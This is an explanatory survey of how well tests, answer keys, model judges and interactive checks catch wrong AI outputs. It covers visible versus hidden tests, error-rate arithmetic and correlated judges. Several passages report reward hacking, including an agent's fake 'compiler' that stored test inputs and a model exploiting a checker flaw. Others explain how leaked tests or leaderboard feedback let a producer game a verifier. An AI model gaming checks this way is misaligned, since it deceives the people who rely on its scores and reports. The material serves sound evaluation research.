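# How reliable verifiers of AI outputs are when they see only public evidence, and when they hold private information

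## What a verifier sees and how its mistakes are counted

AI models write programs, answer exam questions, work out rules from examples and compile reports, and they produce more than people can check line by line. A verifier is anything that decides whether to accept a finished output, such as a suite of tests, a program that compares an answer with a key, a second language model, or a person. The producer is the model that made the output. Verifiers decide which code a company ships and what score a model gets on a benchmark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way of training models to reason, the verdict is also the reward, so a mistaken verdict trains the model in the wrong direction.

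How often a verifier errs depends a good deal on the information it has. Public evidence is what both the producer and the verifier can see, such as the task text, sample tests and worked examples. Private information is what the verifier can use but the producer could not see while making the output. Hidden tests, which run only on the finished program, are the most familiar kind.

### A function that passes every sample

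Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and it comes with two sample tests: [3, 1, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], and [9, 4] must become [4, 9]. The producer writes a function that first turns the list into a set, which keeps only one copy of each value, and then sorts the set. The function passes both tests and would pass a hundred more like them, because none would contain a repeated value. But it turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2]. The function is a consistent but false output, meaning that it agrees with all the evidence the verifier sees but is wrong. A verifier with a single hidden test containing a repeated value would reject it.

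Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a function much like this one written by ChatGPT. It answered a problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python exercises, that asks for the sorted unique elements that two lists have in common. The function sorted the elements correctly, but its last line converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to stay in order on the benchmark's own inputs. When the researchers added an input with the list 6, 8, 1 as both arguments, the function returned them out of order.

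A programmer reading the code might well have caught the sorting function, since the task text asks for the whole list and a set discards duplicates. The public evidence was enough for a careful reader, though not for the sample tests. In other tasks, even a careful reader can't settle the answer from the evidence alone. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show a few worked examples and ask for the output on a new input, and *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) points out that countless rules fit the examples but fail on that input. People converge on the intended rule because they share certain habits of thought, which logic alone does not supply. Closer reading helps a verifier only if it has overlooked evidence that would settle the question.

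### New evidence and unpredictability

The hidden test on the input 2, 1, 2 provides new evidence because it distinguishes functions that keep repeated values from functions that drop them, which the samples do not. It would do this even if the examiner published it in advance, as long as the producer kept writing general sorting functions. But a producer that knows the test could instead write a function that returns 1, 2, 2 for that input and drops repeats everywhere else. Keeping the test secret prevents this, because the producer can't fit its output to a test it can't predict.

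Both effects show up in *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks that range from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests join tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test runs a query that does both. Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Some of their programs had features that worked alone but failed together, which only a new kind of test could reveal. Another program was a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of stored test inputs. The hidden tests exposed it because the agent couldn't predict their inputs. If it had seen them, it could have stored those as well.

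Zhao and colleagues call the drop from visible to hidden score a "reward hacking gap", and argue that a program which met the specification would pass both suites. This shows that the failing programs are wrong, but not that the tests were gamed. The sorting function, for example, would produce a gap through simple oversight. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying this kind of gaming, does not count passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as sufficient evidence of it, and looks in the code for copied test values or hard-coded answers. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists other possible explanations for a gap, including harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and noise. On its task of designing a multistorey concrete building, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs, and about half of that excess was associated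 with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

Some checks work only if the verifier has both the original records and a random choice of what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who must decide whether to trust a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser writes out every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random each round, and compares the relevant times with the original records. Without the records, the model could hide an overlap by misquoting the time of a keynote. If the organiser always checked the same entries, a model that knew which ones could leave the conflict somewhere else. With both the records and the random draw, a schedule that contains a conflict fails each draw with probability at least 1/J, where J is the number of requirements, whatever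 the model replies.

The common forms of private information supply the two ingredients in different measure.

| What the verifier uses | New evidence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Yes, where they exercise behaviour the samples miss | Yes, until they leak or the producer gets many tries |
| Answer key | Yes, about the final answer | Only while the key stays secret |
| Source records | Yes, if the producer did not write them | None by themselves |
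| Re-execution | Yes, a fresh result to compare with the reported one | None on the same inputs, some on new ones |
| Random spot checks | Only through whatever each check consults | Yes |

The proviso about many tries matters in practice. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for solving programming-contest problems, allowed only ten submissions per problem against the hidden tests in its main setting, partly to stop systems from exploiting the score through repeated tries. In one respect, a leak does less harm to an answer key than to hidden tests. A wrong program can pass leaked tests, but an answer copied from a leaked key is still right, although it is no longer good evidence of the producer's ability.

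Source records count as private information only when they come from outside the producer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) built scientific reports, each with a results file and a run log, and planted faults in some of them. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports in which the documents disagreed, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written the same wrong value into the report, the results file and the log. Running the code again gives the verifier evidence that the documents cannot. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) argues more generally that a log may leave out the final state of the work, and that a verifier limited to the log can judge only what the agent recorded. Tests and direct inspection of files provide evidence beyond the agent's own account.

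Random spot checks can have the opposite weakness. In the auditing model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an audit happens with a set probability and draws claims at random from a fixed list, so the producer cannot predict which claims will be checked. But the checks mostly test whether a submission has the right form and whether its fields agree with one another, so a false submission that is coherent throughout would pass any check of that kind.

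Whether a verifier's errors are predictable matters most when the producer learns from its verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error in training, separates random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. It describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for some arithmetic tasks had a flaw triggered by the word "python". The model trained against this checker got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

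### Three rates

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, a standard of correctness that may itself contain errors. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. To judge how far to trust an accepted output, a user needs a third rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

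Reporting only the false-acceptance rate or only the false-rejection rate can mislead, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every case, and these accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. Combining the two rates into one overall error rate is also misleading, because it hides which kind of mistake the verifier tends to make. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studies models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the models were far more prone to false acceptance than to false rejection.

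The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates and on how many outputs were wrong to begin with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 300 are correct and the verifier accepts all of them. If it uses a public check with a false-acceptance rate of 20%, it also accepts 140 of the 700 wrong outputs, so 32% of the 440 it accepts are wrong. If it uses a private check with a rate of 2%, it accepts 14 wrong outputs, so 4% of the 314 it accepts are wrong.

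Now give the same two checks to a weaker producer that gets only 100 of the 1,000 right. The public check passes 180 of the 900 wrong outputs alongside the 100 correct ones, and 64% of what it accepts is wrong. Nothing about the check has changed. The private check passes 18 wrong outputs, and its figure rises to 15%. In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, a the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate, then

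wrong share among accepted = a·w ÷ (a·w + (1 − r)·(1 − w)).

False rejections also raise the share of wrong outputs among those accepted, because they remove correct ones. If the private check in the first example rejected half of the 300 correct outputs, the wrong share among those it accepted would roughly double, to 9%.

The effect can also make a poor verifier look good, as some of Dong's other data show. A small Claude model wrote 1,080 solutions to short Python problems. Sixty failed the visible tests, 110 passed them but failed the hidden ones, and 910 passed both. If the hidden tests are the standard, 170 programs were wrong and the visible tests accepted 110 of them, a false-acceptance rate of 65%. Yet only 11% of the accepted programs were wrong, because the model was good at the task.

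The arithmetic above assumes that the false-acceptance rate stays fixed when the producer changes, which may not be true of real verifiers. A stronger producer makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was checking got stronger. A rate measured on one producer's outputs therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another's.

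### What "false positive" means

The term "false positive" has two opposite meanings in the literature on verifiers. In work on test suites and rewards, it means a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and both *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* and Gupta and Joshi use it that way. In work on finding defects, it means a correct output that the verifier rejects. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines a false-positive result as one that reports a defect where none exists, with "false-fail" as a synonym. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* includes the same sense for security tools, where it means an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability. Papers on AI code review tend to use this second meaning. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, use the term for spurious findings, and Dong uses it for a flag on code that passes the hidden tests.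 A "low false-positive rate" can therefore mean either that a verifier accepts few bad programs or that it rejects few good ones. The following sections report all figures as "false acceptance" or "false rejection", whatever terms the sources use, because each of these has only one meaning.

Papers that agree on the direction of the mistake can still divide by different totals. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) audited the checks that benchmarks apply to GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In their main set of 364 kernels, 268 were bad, meaning they broke the terms of the task. The check from the KernelBench benchmark accepted 203 of those 268, or 76%, which Li and colleagues call the "miss rate". It accepted 291 kernels in total, so 70% of the accepted kernels were bad, which they call the "false-accept rate". In the terms defined above, 76% is the false-acceptance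 rate and 70% is the wrong share among accepted outputs. Because 74% of the kernels were bad before any check, KernelBench's check lowered the bad share by only about 4 percentage points.

The measured error rate here also depends on the choice of ground truth. Most of the bad kernels broke a rule against handing the core work to an existing library, and comparing outputs cannot detect that violation when the outputs match. Human reviewers who applied a looser rule about libraries judged about 50% of the kernels KernelBench accepted to be wrong.

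The "false positive rate" in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* is likewise a share of accepted programs. The researchers read one accepted solution to each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the contest dataset's original tests, 62% of the accepted solutions were wrong. Adding tests and removing problems with too few lowered that to 4%. Because the model had made a million attempts at each problem, a test suite could reject nearly every wrong program and still accept more wrong programs than correct ones.

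## What extra and unpredictable checks can guarantee

### How many random tests are enough

The simplest guarantee applies when the verifier draws its tests at random and the producer knew nothing about them. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share e of inputs. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − e)^n.

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing 10 such tests. The verifier needs 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

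The value of e depends on how the verifier draws the inputs. The sorting function in the previous section, which drops repeated values, fails only on lists that contain a repeat. If the verifier draws lists of five whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, about 1% of the lists contain a repeat, and the function passes 59 tests 55% of the time. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and two tests catch the fault about 90% of the time. A tester who thinks to include a repeat needs only one test. Random testing therefore protects against faults that are common under the chosen draw but gives little protection against rare ones, however serious.

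The bound also assumes a single program. Often a model writes many candidates and the verifier keeps one because it passed, which gives a bad program many chances to be lucky. If 1,000 candidates are each wrong on 5% of inputs, nearly 50 of them will pass all 59 tests. To allow for this, note that each bad candidate passes with probability at most exp(−en), so the chance that any of N does so is at most N·exp(−en). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk d gives

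n = ln(N/d) ÷ e.

For N = 1,000 and e = d = 5%, that is about 198 tests. The verifier can then be 95% confident that no candidate with an error share of 5% or more has survived, so it can pick any survivor. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a million candidates would require about 336.

Neither bound covers tests that the producer has seen. A program that stores the answers to the tests passes all of them with probability 1, whatever n is. The selection bound fails because N counts only candidates that existed before the draw, while a producer who has seen the tests is effectively choosing from every program it could write. The bound can be repaired by making N count all of those programs. There are 2^8,000 programs of 8,000 bits (about 1,000 characters), which raises the number of tests needed to about 111,000. A program of that length that passes that many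 random tests is probably right on most inputs, even if its author saw every test, because it is too short to store the answers. But there are usually only a handful of sample tests, and a producer can write a program long enough to store them all, like the fake compiler in SpecBench.

### Resampling until something passes

A common way to use a verifier is to let the model try again until an output passes. If each try is right with probability p, the previous section's formula, with a and r again the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, makes the accepted output right with probability

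p(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. More tries make it more likely that some output passes, but they can't make a passing output more reliable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling when many people hoped that a weak model with enough tries could match a strong one. They used HumanEval's original test suite as the verifier and the much larger suite that Liu and colleagues had added as the ground truth, then did the same with MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and at least 50 for each MBPP task. The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger suite. Even with unlimited tries, many of the weaker models would not have matched the single-try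 accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. These models are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

The study also fits a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate per try, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these numbers, the formula gives an accepted program a 96% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 37% chance on a hard one. Unlimited tries would therefore raise overall accuracy from 56% to at most 72% with these tests, and to 100% with a perfect verifier.

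This mixture of tasks explains why programs accepted after many tries were wrong more often than those accepted early, although each try is independent of the last. A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In the fitted model, one rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the third try already does more harm than good on average. On the real samples, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more tries for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

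Their ground truth also had errors, so they dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the larger suite, mostly because its checker broke on large numbers. Most of the remaining effect came from tasks with poor original tests, as expected from the formula, since a is high for those tasks.

A verifier that never accepts a wrong output has no ceiling, because the formula equals 1 when a = 0. False rejections then lead only to extra tries. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs come close to this. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that these programs certify only the formal statement, which may not express the problem someone meant to solve.

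*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds how soon the ceiling matters for verifiers that make false acceptances. With N tries per task, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the verifier's average false-acceptance rate. At a rate of 1%, the loss over five tries is at most 5 percentage points. At the 25% in the Llama example, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at four tries, so it no longer limits the loss.

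Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user chooses the threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones, and the verifier's ROC curve plots this trade-off. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, proved that the shape of the curve determines how accurate resampling can be on a given problem. They also found that, for the same amount of computation, drawing until an output clears a threshold is more accurate than drawing N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. With unlimited computation, the two methods reach the same accuracy.

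That common limit depends on the strictest end of the curve. In the formula above, the odds that an accepted output is right are the producer's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by (1 − r)/a. As the threshold rises, both 1 − r and a shrink towards zero, so the limit depends on their ratio. Suppose a producer is right 20% of the time. If the verifier, at its strictest, is 16 times as likely to accept a right output as a wrong one, accuracy can reach at most 80%. If it is only four times as likely, the limit is 50%. A trial with a few samples per problem uses moderate thresholds, so it provides little information about this ratio. Dorner et al. show that, in general, one can't predict accuracy at high compute from results at low compute, and their experimental results with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems were consistent with this.

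*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compared public and private tests as filters for candidate programs. The researchers used 28 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved in some but fewer than 70% of its attempts. The problems had an average of 2.86 public tests and 37.5 private ones. For each method they compared, the researchers took eight programs per problem, filtered them with the public tests, the private tests, both or neither, and measured the share of remaining programs that were correct. They also built artificial filters that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs.

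Plain resampling got worse as the filter weakened, and so did voting among the programs and rewriting the prompt using test results. Extra samples helped plain resampling mainly when the filter was strong. The researchers' own method, which trains the model on practice problems that the model generates around the target problem, was much less sensitive to the filter. With no filter, it raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. It still relies on hidden tests for the practice problems, with answers that come from a reference program and are not shown to the model being trained. On the nine hardest problems, where the model was right at most 10% of the time, the method gained almost nothing. Plain resampling did slightly better than this method on those problems when the filters were strongest, because a strong filter can find a rare correct program.

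A program counts as correct if it passes both the public and private tests, so by definition the combined filter can't make a false acceptance, and the private filter is nearly as safe. The comparison therefore measures how much one loses by having only the public tests, but not how many programs that are actually wrong would pass the private ones.

The artificial filters also show that the number of tests is a poor guide to the strength of a suite. The one that rejects about 75% of wrong programs uses an average of 1.54 tests per problem, fewer than the public filter. Yoshiyama and colleagues could make it so small because they chose tests after seeing which of 512 sample programs were wrong. In practice, a verifier would have to choose tests without that information.

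### Checks that share blind spots

Requiring several checks can raise the limit that a single check puts on a verifier's confidence, and this works very well when the checks err independently. A check that accepts every right output and 30% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by 1/0.3, and five such checks multiply them by more than 400. But checks often err on the same outputs, particularly if they come from the same model or the same author.

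Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes systems in which an output must pass every check. Each wrong output has its own probability α of passing a check, high for subtle errors and low for crude ones. It passes k checks with probability α^k, so the share of all wrong outputs that survive is the average of α^k. This average shrinks more slowly than the k-th power of the average α, because the wrong outputs that survive the early checks tend to have a high α and are therefore more likely to pass the later ones too.

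A blind spot shared by every check is the extreme case. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the same 50 wrong ones get past every check. Then accepted outputs are never more than 500/550, or 91%, correct. The table compares this case with independent checks and with the moderately correlated checks in Han's main example. In every column, half the outputs are right, each check alone accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and no check rejects a right one.

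| Number of checks | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 (Han) | Shared blind spot of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% correct | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 90.9% |

All three columns agree after one check, so measuring a single check can't distinguish them. In the middle column, someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the failure rate after ten checks by a factor of about 3,000. To measure the correlation, Han proposes running the verifier at least twice on each of the producer's own mistakes, because a verifier can be good at catching errors in general and still miss the kind this producer makes. Han tested the estimation method only on simulated data. As evidence that shared blind spots are large in practice, Han cites Tsui's study of 14 open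 models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but they caught the same errors when those came from outside.

Extra checks can also do harm when checks sometimes reject right outputs. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts on average 67% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But few of the right outputs would pass almost every check, compared with somewhat more of the wrong ones. Adding checks therefore eliminates the right outputs faster than the surviving wrong ones, until almost all accepted outputs are wrong.

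In real panels of model judges, errors are strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each of 1,000 items was the majority label among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same level of correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

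The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, about 9%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about one in 10,000 unanimous verdicts. Kohli also tried better ways of weighting the votes, but even with access to the correct labels, these closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

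Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, because a third of the items came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most. But Kohli's model of independent voting allows for item difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. The effective number of votes was also about two when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

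Han mainly advises making checks less alike by changing the model family, the medium or the source of evidence. Kohli's panel already spanned seven families, which suggests that changing the family alone doesn't help much. A test that runs the program, or a record that the producer did not write, is less likely to be wrong on the same outputs as the judges, because it uses evidence they never see.

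### Challenges drawn at random

Tests and judges examine a finished output in a single step. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks the producer (called the "prover" in the literature) questions chosen partly at random. The conference schedule in the previous section is an example. The organiser draws at random from J requirements, so the bound for random tests applies again, with 1/J in place of e.

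Such random draws are inefficient for a long list with a single fault. If one of 100 requirements fails, the organiser needs 299 draws to get false acceptance below 5%, while checking each requirement once takes 100 checks and is certain to find the fault. Random draws are more useful when a fault affects many requirements. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 draws are enough.

For some tasks, the verifier can choose a question that often exposes even a single fault. Freivalds' test, a well-known example, checks whether A times B equals C for matrices A, B and C. The verifier picks a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so five rounds, each with a new random x, miss it at most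 about 3% of the time. Interactive proofs get much of their power from questions of this kind, which a list of scheduling requirements does not by itself provide.

Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to human verifiers who make mistakes. After each passed check, the verifier divides a running measure of evidence by the largest probability that a false claim would pass that check. The verifier accepts the claim when the measure reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk, and rejects it at the first failed check. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, no matter how the prover adapts its answers or when the verifier stops.

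Each extra round makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because the checker may slip, so a long series of checks needs a careful checker. Suppose again that any false schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements and that δ is 5%. If an organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly, 29 passes are needed, and a true claim has a guaranteed chance of 75% of getting through them all, assuming that the model always answers properly. If the organiser gets only 90% of checks right, the number of passes rises to 32 and the guaranteed chance falls to about 3%. A real organiser might do better than this, since not every slip causes a good schedule to fail.

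Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that, in principle, the verifier does not need to keep its random choices secret. Any interactive proof in which the verifier's coin tosses are private has a counterpart, with two extra rounds, in which the prover sees every toss.

In a standard example, a prover claims that two graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, are different no matter how the points are relabelled. In the private version of the test, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess. The test would fail if the coin toss were public, because the prover could read off the answer.

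The public version instead tests how many distinct graphs can be made by relabelling either graph. For graphs without internal symmetries, there are twice as many when the two graphs differ as when one is a relabelling of the other. The verifier publicly draws a random rule that sorts graphs into bins, then a random bin, and asks the prover for a relabelled copy that falls in that bin. Such a copy is more likely to exist when there are more copies overall. The prover sees both draws but can't change the number of copies, because the two graphs determine it before the draws.

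The prover in these protocols commits itself before each public draw. The graphs are fixed before the verifier draws the bin, and the schedule and its records are fixed before the organiser draws a requirement. The organiser even tells the model which requirement was drawn, which does no harm because the model can no longer move the keynote. A producer that reads a published test suite, however, sees the tests before it commits to a program, so it can fit the program to them. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a published suite is as good as a hidden one.

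The closer counterpart of a public coin is a set of tests that the verifier draws publicly after the producer has submitted its program. These tests satisfy the (1 − e)^n bound without secrecy. They require a way to compute the right answer for a new input, such as a trusted reference program, and they work for only one submission, because once the producer has seen them, they are part of the published suite.

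### How reuse wears out a private check

A secret suite can serve for more than one submission, but each verdict gives the producer some information about it. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves a general bound on the damage, in a paper about systems that try to tell where an image came from. Suppose the verifier has a hidden state drawn at random, and any fixed output would fool at most a share ρ of the possible states. Each reply the verifier gives is one of M symbols. After q replies, the producer can have seen at most M^q different histories, and each history leads to one final output. Its chance of success is therefore at most

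M^q × ρ.

For hidden tests, the state is the random choice of tests, and ρ is (1 − e)^n. With 59 tests and e = 5%, ρ is just under 5%. If each reply is yes or no, the bound is 78% after four replies and exceeds 100% after five, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the risk at 5% after ten replies, the verifier needs about 199 tests. This is nearly the same number as for a choice among 1,000 candidates, because ten yes-or-no replies allow 1,024 histories.

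The bound is a worst case, and the number of tests needed depends heavily on the form of the feedback. If a producer submits whole programs, receives only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, it continues only after an unbroken run of failures. Ten submissions therefore amount to ten candidates, and about 106 tests are enough. At the other extreme, a verifier that reports which of 59 tests failed has 2^59 possible replies, and the guarantee no longer holds after one reply.

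Leaderboard scores fall in between, and they can leak a lot about the hidden labels. Suppose a contest has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and reports the exact score of each entry. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the others, so they score slightly above 50% too. A majority vote over all the sets then scores about 79% on the hidden labels. The contestant has learned nothing about the task, and the same procedure would score 50% on fresh data.

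Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard to resist this sort of overfitting. Organisers had previously relied on rules of thumb, such as rounding scores or limiting how often a team could submit. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so teams learn almost nothing from most submissions. Blum and Hardt proved an accuracy guarantee that holds even when contestants adapt to earlier scores. The Ladder also worked well on real submission files from a competition on the contest site Kaggle.

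Another paper of the same year, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), applies the idea to scientific data. An analyst may do anything with one part of the data, but can consult the other part, the holdout, only through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals. The proof works because the whole exchange between analyst and holdout has a short description, so there are again few possible histories to count. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses such a holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size, so doubling the holdout quadruples that number. A verifier that answers queries indefinitely will therefore eventually need new private material.

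Secrecy also can't supply evidence that the material lacks. Yao points out that a private image detector is harder to probe than a public one, but it can't tell where an image came from if the pixels contain no trace of its origin. In the testing bound, this is the case e = 0, where the wrong output agrees with the right one on every check the verifier could draw, so it passes however many are drawn. Dong's reports with the same wrong value in all three documents are an example. A verifier that secretly chose at random which documents to compare would find agreement every time.

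## Programs checked with visible and hidden tests

The guarantees in the previous section assume a rate at which wrong programs fail a test. Researchers measure this rate on real programs by running the same finished programs on a visible test suite and on a larger or hidden one, then counting those that pass the first and fail the second.

Studies often report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because measuring it only requires running the hidden tests on programs that passed the visible ones. Calculating the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, also requires knowing how many rejected programs were wrong. Both calculations use the hidden tests as the ground truth, so the results are too high when those tests reject correct programs and too low when they miss faults, both of which happen.

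### The early estimates

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the researchers avoided this problem by reading accepted programs themselves. Besides the contest problems described earlier, they checked two older benchmarks, reading one accepted program for each of 50 problems. Of the accepted programs they read, 60% were wrong for APPS, a large collection of programming problems, and 30% were wrong for HumanEval.

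APPS had the higher figure even though it averaged 21 tests per problem and HumanEval fewer than 8. The researchers point out that an average can hide problems with very few tests, and that many tests may cover similar cases. The APPS problems were also harder, and the model had 10,000 tries at each instead of 200, which gives wrong programs more chances to pass. The samples of 50 programs are also small, so the 95% interval for the APPS figure runs from about 45% to 74%. The 4% reported for the improved contest suite is two programs, and the true share could be as high as about 14%.

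The APPS figure has since circulated without these details. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, but gives no method for the figure. It matches the earlier hand check, so it probably comes from there. If so, it describes 50 programs by a one-billion-parameter model from 2022. With a model that usually gets the task right, a smaller share of the programs passing the same tests would be wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* also states that 46% of the programs passing the improved contest suite are correct but too slow. In the AlphaCode paper, 46% are either wrong or too slow, which leaves about 42% that are correct but too slow.

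In 2023 Liu and colleagues checked programs by computation instead of by reading them. Their EvalPlus project extended HumanEval into HumanEval+, which has about 764 additional tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). They generated the tests by altering existing inputs and comparing the outputs of different programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, ran 164 HumanEval solutions that a published dataset labels correct, and 17 failed HumanEval+. Of the 164 deliberately broken versions in the same dataset, 12 passed the original tests and 5 passed the larger suite. The original tests therefore had a false-acceptance rate of about 7% on planted bugs. This rate is not comparable with the 30% above, because the denominators differ and the bugs have a different origin.

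Some faults show up only on particular inputs. He and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive solution walks each path separately. Paths in a random tree are short, so the program finishes in time however many random trees the verifier tries. On a tree that is one long chain, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes. To find such cases, He and colleagues prompt a language model to describe naive solutions, identify situations that would break them, and write programs that generate those inputs. To get the expected outputs, they run solutions written by human contestants and require the results to agree.

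The new tests were scored against the verdicts of the original contest websites. Their precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, was higher than that of existing tests by 11 percentage points on average and by up to 40 on harder problems.

### What stricter tests cost

CodeContests, the dataset behind the AlphaCode contest figures, also lets researchers measure the false-acceptance rate directly, because it includes human contestants' programs, labeled correct or incorrect. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had a model write programs that generate new inputs. They took the expected outputs from correct human solutions and kept a batch of tests only if at least two solutions agreed on every output in it.

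On 257 problems from a random sample, the existing tests accepted an average of 8.27% of the incorrect programs. Adding new tests reduced this to 2.11%. The median was only 0.60% before the addition and zero after it, so a minority of badly tested problems accounted for most of the average. The number of problems on which the tests accepted more than 5% of incorrect programs fell from 81 to 27.

The new tests also lowered the average share of programs labelled correct that passed, from 99.99% to 89.98%. Some rejections were justified. On one problem, the tests exposed real bugs in 7% of these programs. But on another, the generated inputs were so demanding that only 12% passed, and most of the failures were timeouts. On a third, fewer than half passed because an input broke the task's rules. These figures predate the cleaning of the suite, when Chambon and colleagues removed tests that too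 many correct programs failed and dropped problems whose labels remained doubtful. They were wary of cleaning too strictly, because the problems that survive may be the easy ones, whose original tests were already adequate.

Even the uncleaned suite would usually make an accepted program more trustworthy. If half of a producer's programs were wrong and the average rates for human programs applied, the share of accepted programs that were wrong would fall from 7.6% to 2.3%. If 90% of the producer's programs were wrong, that share would fall from 43% to 17%.

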